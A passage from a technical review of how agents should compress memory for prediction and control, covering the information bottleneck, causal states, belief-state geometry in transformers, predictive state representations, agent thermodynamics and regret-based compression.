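The two processes also respond differently to a smaller β. For the even process, the bottleneck curve is the diagonal described earlier for cases where X determines Y, so every β above 1 selects the full pair of causal states. For the golden mean process, the best memory is empty until β reaches about 2.71. At β = 4, the best encoder always records a 1 as a 1, but records a 0 correctly only 81% of the time. It never records a 1 as a 0, because a 0 can follow a 1 but the forecast for a recorded 0 rules that out, which would make the divergence infinite. This memory keeps 0.61 bits about the past and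 0.19 bits about the future. By β = 10, the encoder records 99.8% of the 0s correctly. Even the most efficient memory of this process keeps about 2.7 bits about the past for every bit about the future, so an agent can't avoid the overhead by accepting worse forecasts.

### Updating the memory one observation at a time

An agent has to compute its new memory from the old memory and the new observation alone, and causal states always allow this. After a new symbol x,

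P(future | past, x) = P(x, then future | past) / P(x | past).

Two pasts in the same causal state give the same values for both terms on the right. They therefore imply the same futures after the same new symbol, so they still share a state. In the even process, for instance, each 0 sets the state to even, and each 1 switches it between even and odd. An agent can follow this rule indefinitely with one bit of memory.

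An agent that keeps a window of recent symbols does much worse on the same process, because a window of any length may contain only 1s. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, calculate that if the windows on the past and the future have equal length, each must hold at least eight symbols to capture 90% of the predictive information. Still and colleagues used three past and two future symbols, which share only 0.292 bits, less than a third of the predictive information. One-third of the three-symbol pasts are 111, which doesn't reveal whether the count is even or odd, so the bottleneck method assigns them a separate third state. The resulting memory takes about 1.5 bits, more than the 0.918 bits an agent needs if it updates its state with each new symbol.

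A lossy memory is not necessarily updatable. The repeating sequence 00110011…, which is equally likely to start at any of its four positions, has four causal states and 2 bits of predictive information. Still and colleagues found that the best one-bit memory for predicting the next two symbols records whether they will be equal or different. This particular memory is easy to update, because equal and different pairs alternate at each step.

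Another one-bit memory records what the next symbol will be. It also carries exactly one bit about the future, so it gets the same score under the bottleneck. Suppose it records that the next symbol will be 0, and a 0 arrives. That 0 could be the first or the second of its pair, and the agent can't predict the next symbol without knowing which. The agent would therefore need the full 2 bits to keep this one-bit memory up to date.

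The objective doesn't capture this difference because it scores a memory at a single moment, as a summary of the entire past. An agent's problem is stricter because its memory must be compact, predictive and also computable from its own previous value. Marzen and Crutchfield mention the recursive information bottleneck, a variant for finding a lossy machine instead of a lossy statistic, and treat it as a departure from the original framework.

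### When the causal states are too many to store

The even process needs an unlimited window, since no fixed number of recent symbols always determines the state. Marzen and Crutchfield report that the overwhelming majority of processes with finitely many hidden states have this property. The even process is still easy to track because it has only two recurring causal states. Other processes have infinitely many, even when the mechanism that produces the data is small. When weather has hidden wet and dry spells, for example, each different record of the sky usually gives the agent a slightly different probability of a wet spell, and each probability leads to a different forecast. Marzen and Crutchfield say that for many processes, perhaps most, the statistical complexity is infinite, and no finite memory can hold the exact causal state.

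An agent can often predict the future almost as well as possible with a small memory. In *Structure or Noise?* (2007), Still and Crutchfield computed the bottleneck curve for the *simple nondeterministic source*, a binary process with infinitely many causal states. They used pasts of five symbols and futures of two, for which the process has six distinguishable states.

| Number of memory states | Bits kept about the past | Predictive information lost |
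|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Still and Crutchfield consider the three-state model a good compromise. Two of its states match the most distinctive forecasts, and the remaining state averages over the others. Looking for exact equality between forecasts would not reveal these three groups, so the bottleneck adds something here to the theory of causal states. However, the percentages apply to futures of only two symbols, and a memory that predicts two symbols almost perfectly may still lose information about later ones.

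The computation required grows quickly with window length. For a binary process with M past and N future symbols, the method needs the probabilities of up to 2^(M+N) sequences. Marzen and Crutchfield estimated that the computers of the time could handle at most about 16 symbols on each side, and that researchers often used fewer than five. They propose building the exact predictive model first and then compressing its states, which they prove gives the same result as compressing whole pasts. They also replace the future with *reverse-time causal states*, which group futures that imply the same distribution over pasts. For the even process, this reduces the problem to a two-by-two table. However, their method requires the causal states in advance. If there are infinitely many, they have to be approximated, and Marzen and Crutchfield leave open how approximation errors affect the curve.

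An agent that learns from a limited record finds too many states because it mistakes chance patterns for real ones. Still and colleagues tested a correction for this on records of only 100 symbols. The correction subtracts the estimated sampling error, here about 0.023 bits per memory state, from the apparent information about the future. The corrected information was highest with two states for the golden mean process and three for the even process, which are the correct numbers for the three-symbol pasts they used. The estimated complexity of the golden mean process was 0.938 bits, close to the true value of 0.918.

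### Neurons compared with the bound

Experimenters can use the bottleneck curve to judge a real memory. They measure how many bits a group of neurons carries about past input and how many about future input, and plot the two numbers as a point. They then compute the curve for the same kind of input. If the point lies on the curve, no other code with that many bits about the past could carry more about the future.

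*Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system* applies this test to the VS network, a group of motion-sensitive neurons in the fly. It compares the information that the voltages in the cells' output fibres carry about the network's past input current with the information they carry about its future input. During evasive flight manoeuvres, the network came close to the bound for input 10 milliseconds ahead, as did groups of only three cells.

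Palmer, Marre, Berry and Bialek made the comparison for neurons in the retina in 2015. The retina needs to predict because its own processing takes time. *Learning to read out predictive information in early visual processing* (Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer, 2017) puts the delay at 50 to 80 milliseconds in the salamander, and describes the retina's output cells as performing the predictive computation efficiently. A review, *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, calls the retina "impressively close to the information-theoretic limit". It also stresses that a visual system may have to encode seemingly irrelevant information about the past to encode what matters for the future, as an observer of the golden mean process must.

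These results are evidence that the neurons' code is economical, but they do not establish that it is sufficient for prediction. A code can lie exactly on the curve and still miss much of the predictive information, as the golden mean memory at β = 4 misses 24%. The neurons also may not keep the minimal sufficient statistic, which corresponds to the point where the curve reaches its full height. The bound depends on the statistics of the input and on how far ahead the experimenters look, so a code that is close to optimal for one kind of motion may be wasteful for another.

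### Belief states in transformers

The best-known evidence from artificial systems concerns transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and learns to predict the next one. At each position it holds a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer updates in turn. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked whether these numbers contain the belief state of an ideal observer.

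They trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which are processes whose visible symbols depend on a hidden state that changes at random. Because the experimenters knew the rules of each process, they could calculate the correct belief after any sequence. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving between hidden states while producing the symbol x, then the new belief is

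η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The transformers never saw these beliefs or the hidden states.

One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the three belief probabilities, and the map's output showed the same fractal. The fractal was just as clear when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

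In Mess3, the next-token forecast determines the belief, so Mess3 cannot show whether a transformer keeps more than it needs for the next token. A second process produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next token. A transformer trained on this process still represented those states differently. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), against 0.31 for the distances between next-token forecasts. Shai and colleagues found this pattern in all the layers combined, but not in any single layer. They explain that a distinction that doesn't help predict the next token may help predict a later one, so a network that drops it will eventually predict worse.

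This explanation is strongest for a recurrent network, which passes a single memory from each step to the next. A transformer can look back at what it computed for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress its history into one updated state. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer handles Mess3. The ideal update proceeds step by step, but *attention*, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, works on all of them in parallel. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. This produces a fractal with the wrong geometry, which the layer's remaining computation turns into something close to the correct belief geometry.

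If a linear map can recover the belief state from a network's activations, the activations contain nearly everything the past reveals about the future. This is strong evidence that they are approximately sufficient for prediction, but it doesn't show that they are minimal. The Mess3 regression picks out two dimensions from 64 regardless of what the others contain, so a network that also stored the entire sequence would pass. In the process with 36 belief states, many sequences lead to the same belief, and a minimal memory would represent them identically. The regression doesn't check for this, though doing so would test minimality better.

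A later experiment bears more directly on compactness. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. During training, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first, although this made them less accurate, and added dimensions later. (*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar separation in transformers trained on the record of two interacting agents.) For independent processes, the 10-dimensional form can be converted into the 242-dimensional form and back without loss, so it saves dimensions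 but keeps exactly the same information about the past, and both forms would score equally under the information bottleneck.

All these networks were small, and each was tested on the same process it had trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary, openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to work out each process from the sequence alone. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states from their activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of process, the activations held clearly more information about the belief state than the next-letter forecast could account for.

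Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief with the pattern for another, and the predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, a belief includes a forecast of the next letter, and changing that forecast alone might explain the shift. They did not determine whether the rest of the belief influences predictions further ahead.

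The largest model's typical prediction was about as accurate as that of an ideal predictor given only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a simple readout fitted to an intermediate layer predicted better than the model's own output. A memory can therefore hold information that the rest of the system does not use, and a test of behaviour alone would underestimate how much the memory holds.

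The activations also seem to hold more than the belief. Balcells and colleagues took activations from one process and tried to decode the beliefs that an observer would hold if the same letters had come from a related process with different parameters. This worked notably better than a linear map from the true beliefs would allow, and they conclude that the activations contain some information that is not specific to the process at hand. That suggests the memory is not minimal, but there are two reservations. First, it is useful for a model that has to identify the process as it reads to keep track of alternatives. Second, when almost every history leads to its own belief, as can happen with fractal belief sets, even the minimal sufficient statistic discards very little. A useful test of whether the activations keep more than prediction requires would have to measure, in bits and at a stated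 precision, how much they keep about the past, and compare that with the bottleneck curve as the neuroscientists did. None of these transformer experiments included that comparison.

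## What changes when the agent's own actions shape what it predicts?

Most agents influence what they observe next, unlike an observer of the golden mean process, who cannot affect the next symbol. Tishby and Polani note in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that an organism's actions partly control which sensory inputs it receives later. The distribution over futures then depends on the agent's policy. The agent can predict better by remembering more, or by acting to make the future easier to predict.

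### Choosing a memory and a policy together

Still (2009), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, looks for the simplest memory and the simplest policy that together give the agent the most predictive power. The memory is a rule p(m|h) that assigns internal states m to histories h, and the policy is a rule p(a|h) that assigns actions a. After each action the agent observes a stretch of future z. Still chooses both rules to maximise

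I(memory, action; future) − λ I(memory; history) − μ I(action; history).

The weights λ and μ are the number of bits of prediction that the agent will give up to save one bit in its memory and its policy, respectively. When both equal 1/β, the objective is that of the bottleneck problem with an extra compression term for the policy. Separate weights help when only the memory or only the policy has to be compact. For example, robots that send each other their internal states over a narrow channel need compact memories but can have complicated policies.

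To solve the problem, take one history h and one action a, and average log (p(z|m,a)/p(z)) over the memory states that h produces and the futures that follow. The result is a difference between two divergences:

G(h,a) = D(p(z|h,a)‖p(z)) − average over m of D(p(z|h,a)‖p(z|m,a)).

The average of G over histories and actions is the predictive information. Setting derivatives to zero, as for the original bottleneck, gives

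p(a|h) = p(a) exp(G(h,a)/μ) / Z(h),

p(m|h) = p(m) exp(−E(h,m)/λ) / Z′(h),

where E(h,m) is the average of D(p(z|h,a)‖p(z|m,a)) over the actions that the policy takes after h. The equation for the memory is the bottleneck encoder, averaged over actions. Each rule depends on forecasts that the other rule affects, so an algorithm has to alternate between them.

The policy favours actions with a high G. One part of G, the divergence from the average future p(z), is large for actions with unusual results, and Still identifies it with exploration. Another part, the divergence from the memory's forecast, is small for actions whose results the memory predicts well, and Still relates it to control.

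Suppose an agent faces a panel of buttons, and each press makes a display show 0 or 1. Overall, 0 and 1 appear equally often.

| Button | Divergence from the average future (bits) | Divergence from the memory's forecast (bits) | G (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always shows 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the result of a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats an old symbol that the memory holds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
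| Repeats an old symbol that the memory has dropped | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent gains nothing from pressing the coin button because nothing it knows helps to predict the coin. The button that repeats an old symbol is worth pressing only if the agent remembers the symbol. Now suppose the agent presses the 0 button 99% of the time and the 1 button 1%. G is then about 0.01 bits for the 0 button and 6.6 bits for the 1 button, so the policy moves back towards the 1 button.

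As μ falls to zero, the policy becomes deterministic and always picks the action with the highest G. The exploration term remains part of G, so the agent keeps exploring. Reinforcement learning programs often explore by adding randomness to the policy that looks best so far. Still's result shows that exploration doesn't require randomness when the goal is to predict.

The solution assumes that the agent knows how the future depends on the history and the action. It also covers only one decision at a time, not a planned sequence. If the agent must estimate the probabilities, Still suggests guarding against sampling errors by starting with high penalties and lowering them as the agent collects more data.

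### A memory that works until the agent intervenes

When memory is not penalized, Still's solution puts two histories in the same state if they give the same predictions about the future under the agent's policy. The resulting states are the causal states of the agent and its world taken together, and they can change with the policy. A memory that is sufficient for prediction under one policy can therefore be useless under another.

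Suppose an agent watches a gardener who looks after a new seedling each day. In the morning the agent sees whether the soil is dry or moist, which are equally likely. The gardener then waters the seedling or leaves it alone, and by evening it may have wilted. The chances of wilting are:

| Soil | If watered | If not watered |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Moist | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gardener waters exactly when the soil is dry, so the seedling wilts with probability 0.1 every day. The soil then carries no information about wilting. If wilting is the relevant variable, the minimal sufficient statistic is constant, and the bottleneck drops the soil reading at every β.

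Suppose the gardener leaves and the agent takes over. If the agent stops watering, its blank memory still leads it to predict a 10% chance of wilting, but the true chance on dry soil is 90%. The memory was sufficient for passive prediction but lacks *interventional sufficiency*, which means that the agent can predict the result of any action it might take as well from its memory as from the full history.

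The agent could fix this by remembering the soil reading. The problem would be harder if nobody had recorded the soil. Suppose the gardener also makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. In the records, 14% of the watered seedlings wilt, compared with 18% of the unwatered ones, so watering seems to make little difference. In fact, 30% of the seedlings would wilt if the gardener always watered and 50% if the gardener never did. The soil is a *confounder*, a common cause of the watering and the wilting, and a longer record of the same kind would show the same misleading figures.

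In general, a model that only learns to predict observed events cannot determine what would happen under other actions without further assumptions or interventions. This is a standard result of causal inference, which Kim (2026) restates in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*. Kim lists several possible remedies, including assumptions about causes and data that record the actions. In the garden, recording the actions isn't enough, because the records already show when the gardener watered. Someone would have to water some seedlings without regard to the soil, or know how the soil influenced the gardener.

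### Predicting the result of every action

*Tests* make interventional sufficiency precise. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, define a test t as a sequence of actions and observations, a¹o¹a²o²…aᵏoᵏ. Its prediction p(t|h) is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions after history h. They arrange all the predictions in a *system-dynamics matrix*, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The garden table is part of such a matrix. Its columns are the tests "water, then see wilting" and "don't water, then see wilting". Watching the gardener reveals only one entry in each row, and those two entries happen to be equal.

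A memory is interventionally sufficient if it merges two histories only when their entire rows agree. If the agent chooses its actions from this memory alone, the memory is also enough to predict what the agent will observe under its own policy. It therefore keeps at least as many bits as a minimal memory for passive prediction under that policy. In the garden, it keeps one bit and the minimal passive memory keeps none.

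The matrix has infinitely many columns, but the agent may need only a few of them. If the matrix has rank k, the agent can choose k *core tests* q₁, …, q_k, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of theirs:

p(t|h) = w₁(t) p(q₁|h) + … + w_k(t) p(q_k|h).

The weights depend on the test but not on the history, so the k core predictions are a sufficient statistic. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) states the consequence for memory, which is that the agent can remember these predictions instead of the history. After action a and observation o, the agent updates them by

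p(qᵢ|h,a,o) = p(a o qᵢ|h) / p(a o|h).

The numerator and denominator are both predictions of tests, so the agent can compute them from its current core predictions. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) points out that this takes a finite number of prediction functions, one for each action–observation pair and one for each such pair followed by a core test.

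A world with k hidden states needs at most k core tests, so this memory needs no more numbers than a belief state and can need far fewer. Singh and colleagues cite a system, found by Herbert Jaeger, that has three core tests but can't be reproduced by any model with finitely many hidden states. This is possible because a predictive state representation can use negative weights, while a hidden-state model is limited to probabilities. Singh and colleagues also expect predictive state representations to be easier to learn, because tests refer only to things the agent can do and see.

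However, Singh and colleagues note that a matrix of finite rank may have infinitely many different rows. An agent with limited memory then has to round its predictions, as it does for a process with infinitely many causal states. The bottleneck method can determine how to round them, with the test results as the relevant variable. The designer must then also decide how much weight to give each action sequence, since calculating mutual information requires a probability for every sequence.

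Learning the predictions from data brings the confounder back. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* assumes a *blind* policy, which picks actions without using the observations. A gardener who decided by coin toss each morning would have such a policy, and the records would then give all four numbers in the table. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) likewise treats the actions in a test as interventions.

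### Making the future predictable instead of learning about it

The predictive information in Still's objective equals H(future) − H(future | memory, action), where the second term is the remaining prediction error in bits. A passive observer can't change H(future), so maximising predictive information is equivalent to minimising prediction error. An agent can change H(future). If it always presses the button that shows 0, its prediction error and its predictive information are both zero, because the future no longer varies. An agent that only minimised its error would have no reason to do anything else, and neither would a robot that had turned its camera to a blank wall. Under Still's objective, such behaviour has the lowest possible predictive information.

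An agent that presses the 0 and 1 buttons at random with equal probability gets the full bit of predictive information about the next symbol. It needs no memory to do so, and its policy incurs no penalty because random choices carry no information about the history. But the agent's own button presses created this bit. A high score on Still's objective is therefore no evidence that the memory contains anything about the agent's surroundings.

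*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026, working draft) distinguishes learning about a hidden state from *overwriting* it. The setting is deterministic, and a hidden variable fixes the outcomes of all chance events. The agent can predict a target perfectly only if the target is the same in every hidden state compatible with what the agent has seen and done. It can achieve this by observing more to narrow down the hidden states, or by acting so that all of them lead to the same target.

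Let Q be something about the hidden state at the start, V the target at the end, and M the agent's final memory. If M predicts V perfectly, V is a function of M, and the data processing inequality gives

I(Q;M) ≥ I(Q;V).

If V still determines Q, the memory must hold all H(Q) bits about Q. If the agent has overwritten V so that it no longer depends on Q, the bound drops to zero. In Csaky's simplest example, the agent sets the target to 0 and remembers only that it did so. It can then predict the target perfectly with no information about the original state.

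A small benchmark shows how this can hurt the agent later. The hidden state has four bits, and the agent can either inspect it or overwrite the target. Both choices lead to perfect prediction, and Csaky breaks the tie in favour of overwriting. When a later task depends on the original four bits, an agent that inspected them always succeeds, while the agent that overwrote succeeds 6.2% of the time, the same as a one-in-sixteen guess. The result follows from the benchmark's design, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often trained agents would run into it.

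Csaky also derives the capacity that each route needs. Identifying a hidden state takes at least as many bits of memory as the state has entropy. Setting an n-bit system to any desired value, whatever its starting state, takes at least 2ⁿ different action sequences, or n bits of choice added up over the steps. That second figure is the price of full control, and making the system predictable can be much cheaper. A single action sequence that always ends in the same value is enough, and it involves no choice at all. (Csaky discloses that a language model helped to propose the theorem statements and draft proofs, but the inequality above takes one step to check.)

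### The energy cost of remembering an action

Overwriting has a physical price even when it takes no memory. Changing the contents of a physical memory from X_in to X_out at a constant temperature can yield at most

W ≤ H(X_out) − H(X_in)

units of work, where a unit is k_B T ln 2, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Resetting n random bits to zero lowers the entropy by n, so it costs at least n units. Running the process in reverse, by letting n known bits become random, can yield up to n units.

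Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, apply this bound to an agent that exchanges symbols with its environment. In each round, the agent turns its memory and the latest observation into a new memory and a new action. Let M be the agent's memory just after it has acted, A the action and O the observation that follows. Averaged over many rounds, the most work the agent can extract per round is

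H(A|M) − H(O|M) = H(A) − H(O) + I(M;O) − I(M;A).

The entropy of the memory cancels out, so the size of the memory alone does not reduce the work the agent can extract. The agent gains a unit of work for each bit the memory holds about the coming observation, because it can exploit a symbol it can predict, and loses a unit for each bit the memory holds about the action just taken. This loss occurs because the agent extracts work by letting a symbol become random, and a symbol that the memory still determines is not random relative to that memory.

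When actions have no effect on later observations, remembering them has no benefit. Fiderer and colleagues prove that the best agent of any given memory size then outputs random symbols, forgets them, and predicts its observations as well as that size allows. For the golden mean process, this agent extracts 0.333 units per round, while an agent with no memory extracts 0.082. The difference, 0.252, equals the predictive information of the process. The other 0.667 bits in the causal state, which no future observations could reveal, carry no penalty in this accounting.

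When an agent's actions affect what it observes, it may need to remember its own action to predict the next observation. In the simplest environment that Fiderer and colleagues study, action 0 always produces observation 0, and action 1 produces observation 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Agent | H(A\|M) | H(O\|M) | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 about 71% of the time and forgets its choice | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
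| Makes the same choices and remembers them | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |
| Chooses 0 and 1 equally often and forgets | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Remembering the action gives the agent 0.308 bits about the next observation but uses up 0.872 bits of randomness in the action, so the agent has to supply work instead of gaining it. The agent that always chooses 0 predicts perfectly but extracts no work. *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that no fully predictive agent can extract positive work here, and that the most any agent can extract is 0.272.

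This environment has no memory of its own, so the only useful part of the agent's past is its latest action. Fiderer and colleagues therefore also studied a golden mean process with feedback. When the next symbol would normally have even odds, the agent's action shifts those odds by an adjustable amount. In their numerical results, the best agents remembered only some of what would help them predict, except at the two extremes, where the action had no effect or determined the symbol. Agents with three or four memory states did no better than agents with two.

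Fiderer and colleagues conclude that predictive agents are generally inefficient when actions feed back into observations. Their proof covers one environment and their calculations cover one family of environments, so it remains unclear how general this conflict between prediction and efficiency is. They also assume ideal physical processes tuned in advance to the exact statistics of the interaction, and they leave out the work the environment does to produce its symbols. Present-day computers use far more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum, so the small amount of energy saved by forgetting an action would make no noticeable difference. It could matter more in living cells. Fiderer and colleagues cite estimates that ribosomes, which build proteins, decode genetic information using an amount of energy within a factor of ten of the minimum.

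## Should an agent keep what predicts the world or only what bears on its choices?

So far, this report has used the bottleneck to judge a memory by how many bits it carries about what the agent will observe. Most agents also have something to gain or lose, so a designer could instead judge a memory by the choices it lets the agent make. The two standards can rank memories differently even when the agent makes only one decision.

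### An umbrella and a courier

Suppose the agent watching the morning sky decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 1 point if it carries the umbrella on a dry day or gets wet without it, and loses nothing otherwise. If the chance of rain is p, the agent loses 1 − p points on average by carrying the umbrella and p by leaving it at home. It should therefore carry the umbrella when p exceeds 0.5, which is when the sky is grey or black.

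The agent needs only a one-bit note, "light or dark", to make its choice. With that note, its average loss is 0.2 a day, the same as if it knew the precise sky, compared with 0.5 without any note. A second bit about the sky would improve the forecast by 0.047 bits, but it would never change the decision, so it has no value to this agent.

A memory has *control sufficiency* if the best policy that uses only the memory does as well, on average, as the best policy that uses the full history. *Regret* is how much worse the memory-only policy does on average. A memory that keeps only "light or dark" has zero regret for the umbrella decision, so it is sufficient for control, although it isn't sufficient for predicting rain.

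An agent that never observes its payoff may need to remember something that doesn't help it predict what it will observe. Suppose a dispatcher tells a courier each morning which of two identical doors is the right one for a parcel. Nobody answers either door, and the employer counts the courier's mistakes without mentioning them. A courier who forgets the instruction can predict everything they will see, whichever door they choose, as well as one who remembers it, but will pick the wrong door half the time.

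Kim makes the general point that equal forecasts of observations do not guarantee equal values of actions, because the reward may depend on something the forecasts leave out. Prediction does guarantee control if the forecasts cover every action the agent might take and also include the rewards. The value of a plan is then

Σ p(observations, rewards | memory, actions) × (total reward),

summed over everything that could happen, with the actions that the plan prescribes in each case. A memory that gets all these probabilities right gives every plan its true value, so the agent can pick the best one.

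An exact belief state is also enough for control, provided that the agent knows how the world changes and how it generates observations and rewards. This holds for any reward that depends on the hidden state, even if the agent never sees that reward. The courier's hidden state includes which door is correct, so the belief state retains the instruction.

### Which kinds of prediction are enough?

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, distinguish two grades of control sufficiency. A summary is π\*-sufficient if it merges two states only when they have the same optimal policy. It meets the stricter condition, Q\*-sufficiency, if it merges them only when every action has the same value in both, where an action's value is the total reward expected from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Light-or-dark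 is π\*-sufficient but not Q\*-sufficient, because it merges clear and hazy skies even though carrying the umbrella brings an average loss of 0.9 under a clear sky and 0.7 under a hazy one.

A π\*-sufficient summary can represent the optimal policy, but an agent that learns from it by trial and error may never find that policy. Q\*-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the values of actions from experience, converges to the optimal policy.

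Rakelly and colleagues then asked which training objectives produce sufficient summaries. Z_t is the summary of the state at time t, and A_t is the action.

| Quantity to maximise | What it rewards | Sufficient for every reward on states? |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | Predicting the next summary from the current one and the action | Yes |
| I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | Predicting a later summary without knowing the action | No |
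| I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \| Z_t) | Working out the action from the summaries before and after it | No |

The counterexample for the middle row has four states and two actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, but with the actions swapped. If the agent collects its data by acting at random, both states give the same forecast of the next state, so merging them does not hurt performance on this objective. But only one of the next states gives a reward, so the agent needs to act differently in the two states it has merged. It earns 0.5, while an agent with the full state earns 1.0. A similar counterexample shows that the last objective also fails, even when the summary must also predict the immediate reward.

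The same failures appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. A network first learned a summary from 50,000 random moves, and a second program then learned to play from that summary. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so a summary trained to identify actions recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the second program played worse. In another version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper, so under random play its present position doesn't help predict its future position. The summary trained without actions predicted the gripper's position no better than chance. A summary trained to make predictions using the action as well worked in both games.

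The proof for action-conditioned prediction assumes that the agent sees the complete state, its data reach every state, and it maximises the objective exactly. The proof also places no limit on memory, so it doesn't guarantee that discarding information through a bottleneck at a finite β is harmless.

### Measuring distortion by regret

Tishby and colleagues objected that the choice of a distortion measure is usually arbitrary. When the agent has a known decision, however, its payoffs supply one. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, defines the distortion of taking action a after observing x as its regret,

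d(x,a) = U(best action | x) − U(a | x),

where U is the expected payoff. The problem is to find the action probabilities p(a|x) that minimise

I(X;A) + β · average of d(x,a).

β now sets the price of a unit of regret instead of a bit about Y. The action has taken the place of the summary T. By the data processing inequality, the action carries no more information about x than the memory it came from, so for a single decision the cheapest memory is just a recommendation. The best rule has a familiar form:

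p(a|x) = p(a) exp(−β d(x,a)) / Z(x).

This encoder has the same form as the bottleneck's, with regret in place of the divergence between forecasts. Because the regrets are fixed in advance, finding it is an ordinary rate–distortion problem, and the standard alternating algorithm reaches the global optimum.

For the umbrella, the wrong choice has a regret of 0.8 under a clear or black sky and 0.4 under a hazy or grey one. The solution at several prices (with information in natural units inside the objective and in bits in the table) is:

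| β | Wrong choice, clear or black | Wrong choice, hazy or grey | Bits kept | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 17% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 12% | 0.67 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With two-thirds of a bit, the agent gets about 90% of the benefit. The rule is most accurate where a mistake would do the most harm, and makes more errors where the two actions are almost equally good. If each observation has a single best action, the number of bits needed for zero regret equals the entropy of the best action, which here is 1 bit. Walsh proves that the coarsest summary with no regret merges two observations exactly when the same action is best for both.

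Such a summary can need details that look secondary. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident of a conclusion in two cases, but its sources are sound in one and doubtful in the other. Acting on the conclusion is worth 0.50 in the sound case and −0.10 in the doubtful one, and checking first is worth 0.35 in both. If the cases are equally common, a system that stores only its confidence should always check, and it averages 0.35. A system that also stores the quality of its sources can act in the sound case and check in the doubtful one, and it averages 0.425.

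Walsh presents these results as an application of known decision theory and reports no experiment. The results also cover only one decision at a time, which is a serious restriction for an agent with a continuing memory. In the earlier example of weather with hidden wet and dry spells, an agent might carry an umbrella whenever it thinks a wet spell is more likely than a dry one. An agent that is 70% sure of a wet spell and one that is 95% sure would both carry it today. If tomorrow's sky is twice as common in dry spells as in wet ones, their beliefs fall to 49% and 75%, and only the second should then carry an umbrella. A memory that recorded only today's decision would be the same for both agents, so it could not support these different choices. Walsh leaves the many-step problem open and proposes replacing one-step regret with the loss of long-run value.

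### Grouping the states of a maze

Researchers study long-run value using *Markov decision processes*, in which the agent sees the full state of the world and each action brings a reward and changes the state. In *Trading Value and Information in MDPs*, Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012) measured the information a policy uses in each state by how far its action probabilities there depart from a default. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, to compute the policy with the best trade-off between using little information and earning high reward.

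Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, optimise the grouping of states instead of the policy alone. Their agent watches an expert and has to match the expert's performance with as few groups as possible. If φ assigns each state s to a group, the objective to minimise is

(number of groups) + β · average of [V_expert(s) − V_φ(s)],

where V is the expected future reward and the average runs over the states that the expert visits. Abel and colleagues knew of no efficient way to minimise this, so they replaced it with

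H(T) + β · average of D(π_expert(a|s)‖π(a|t)),

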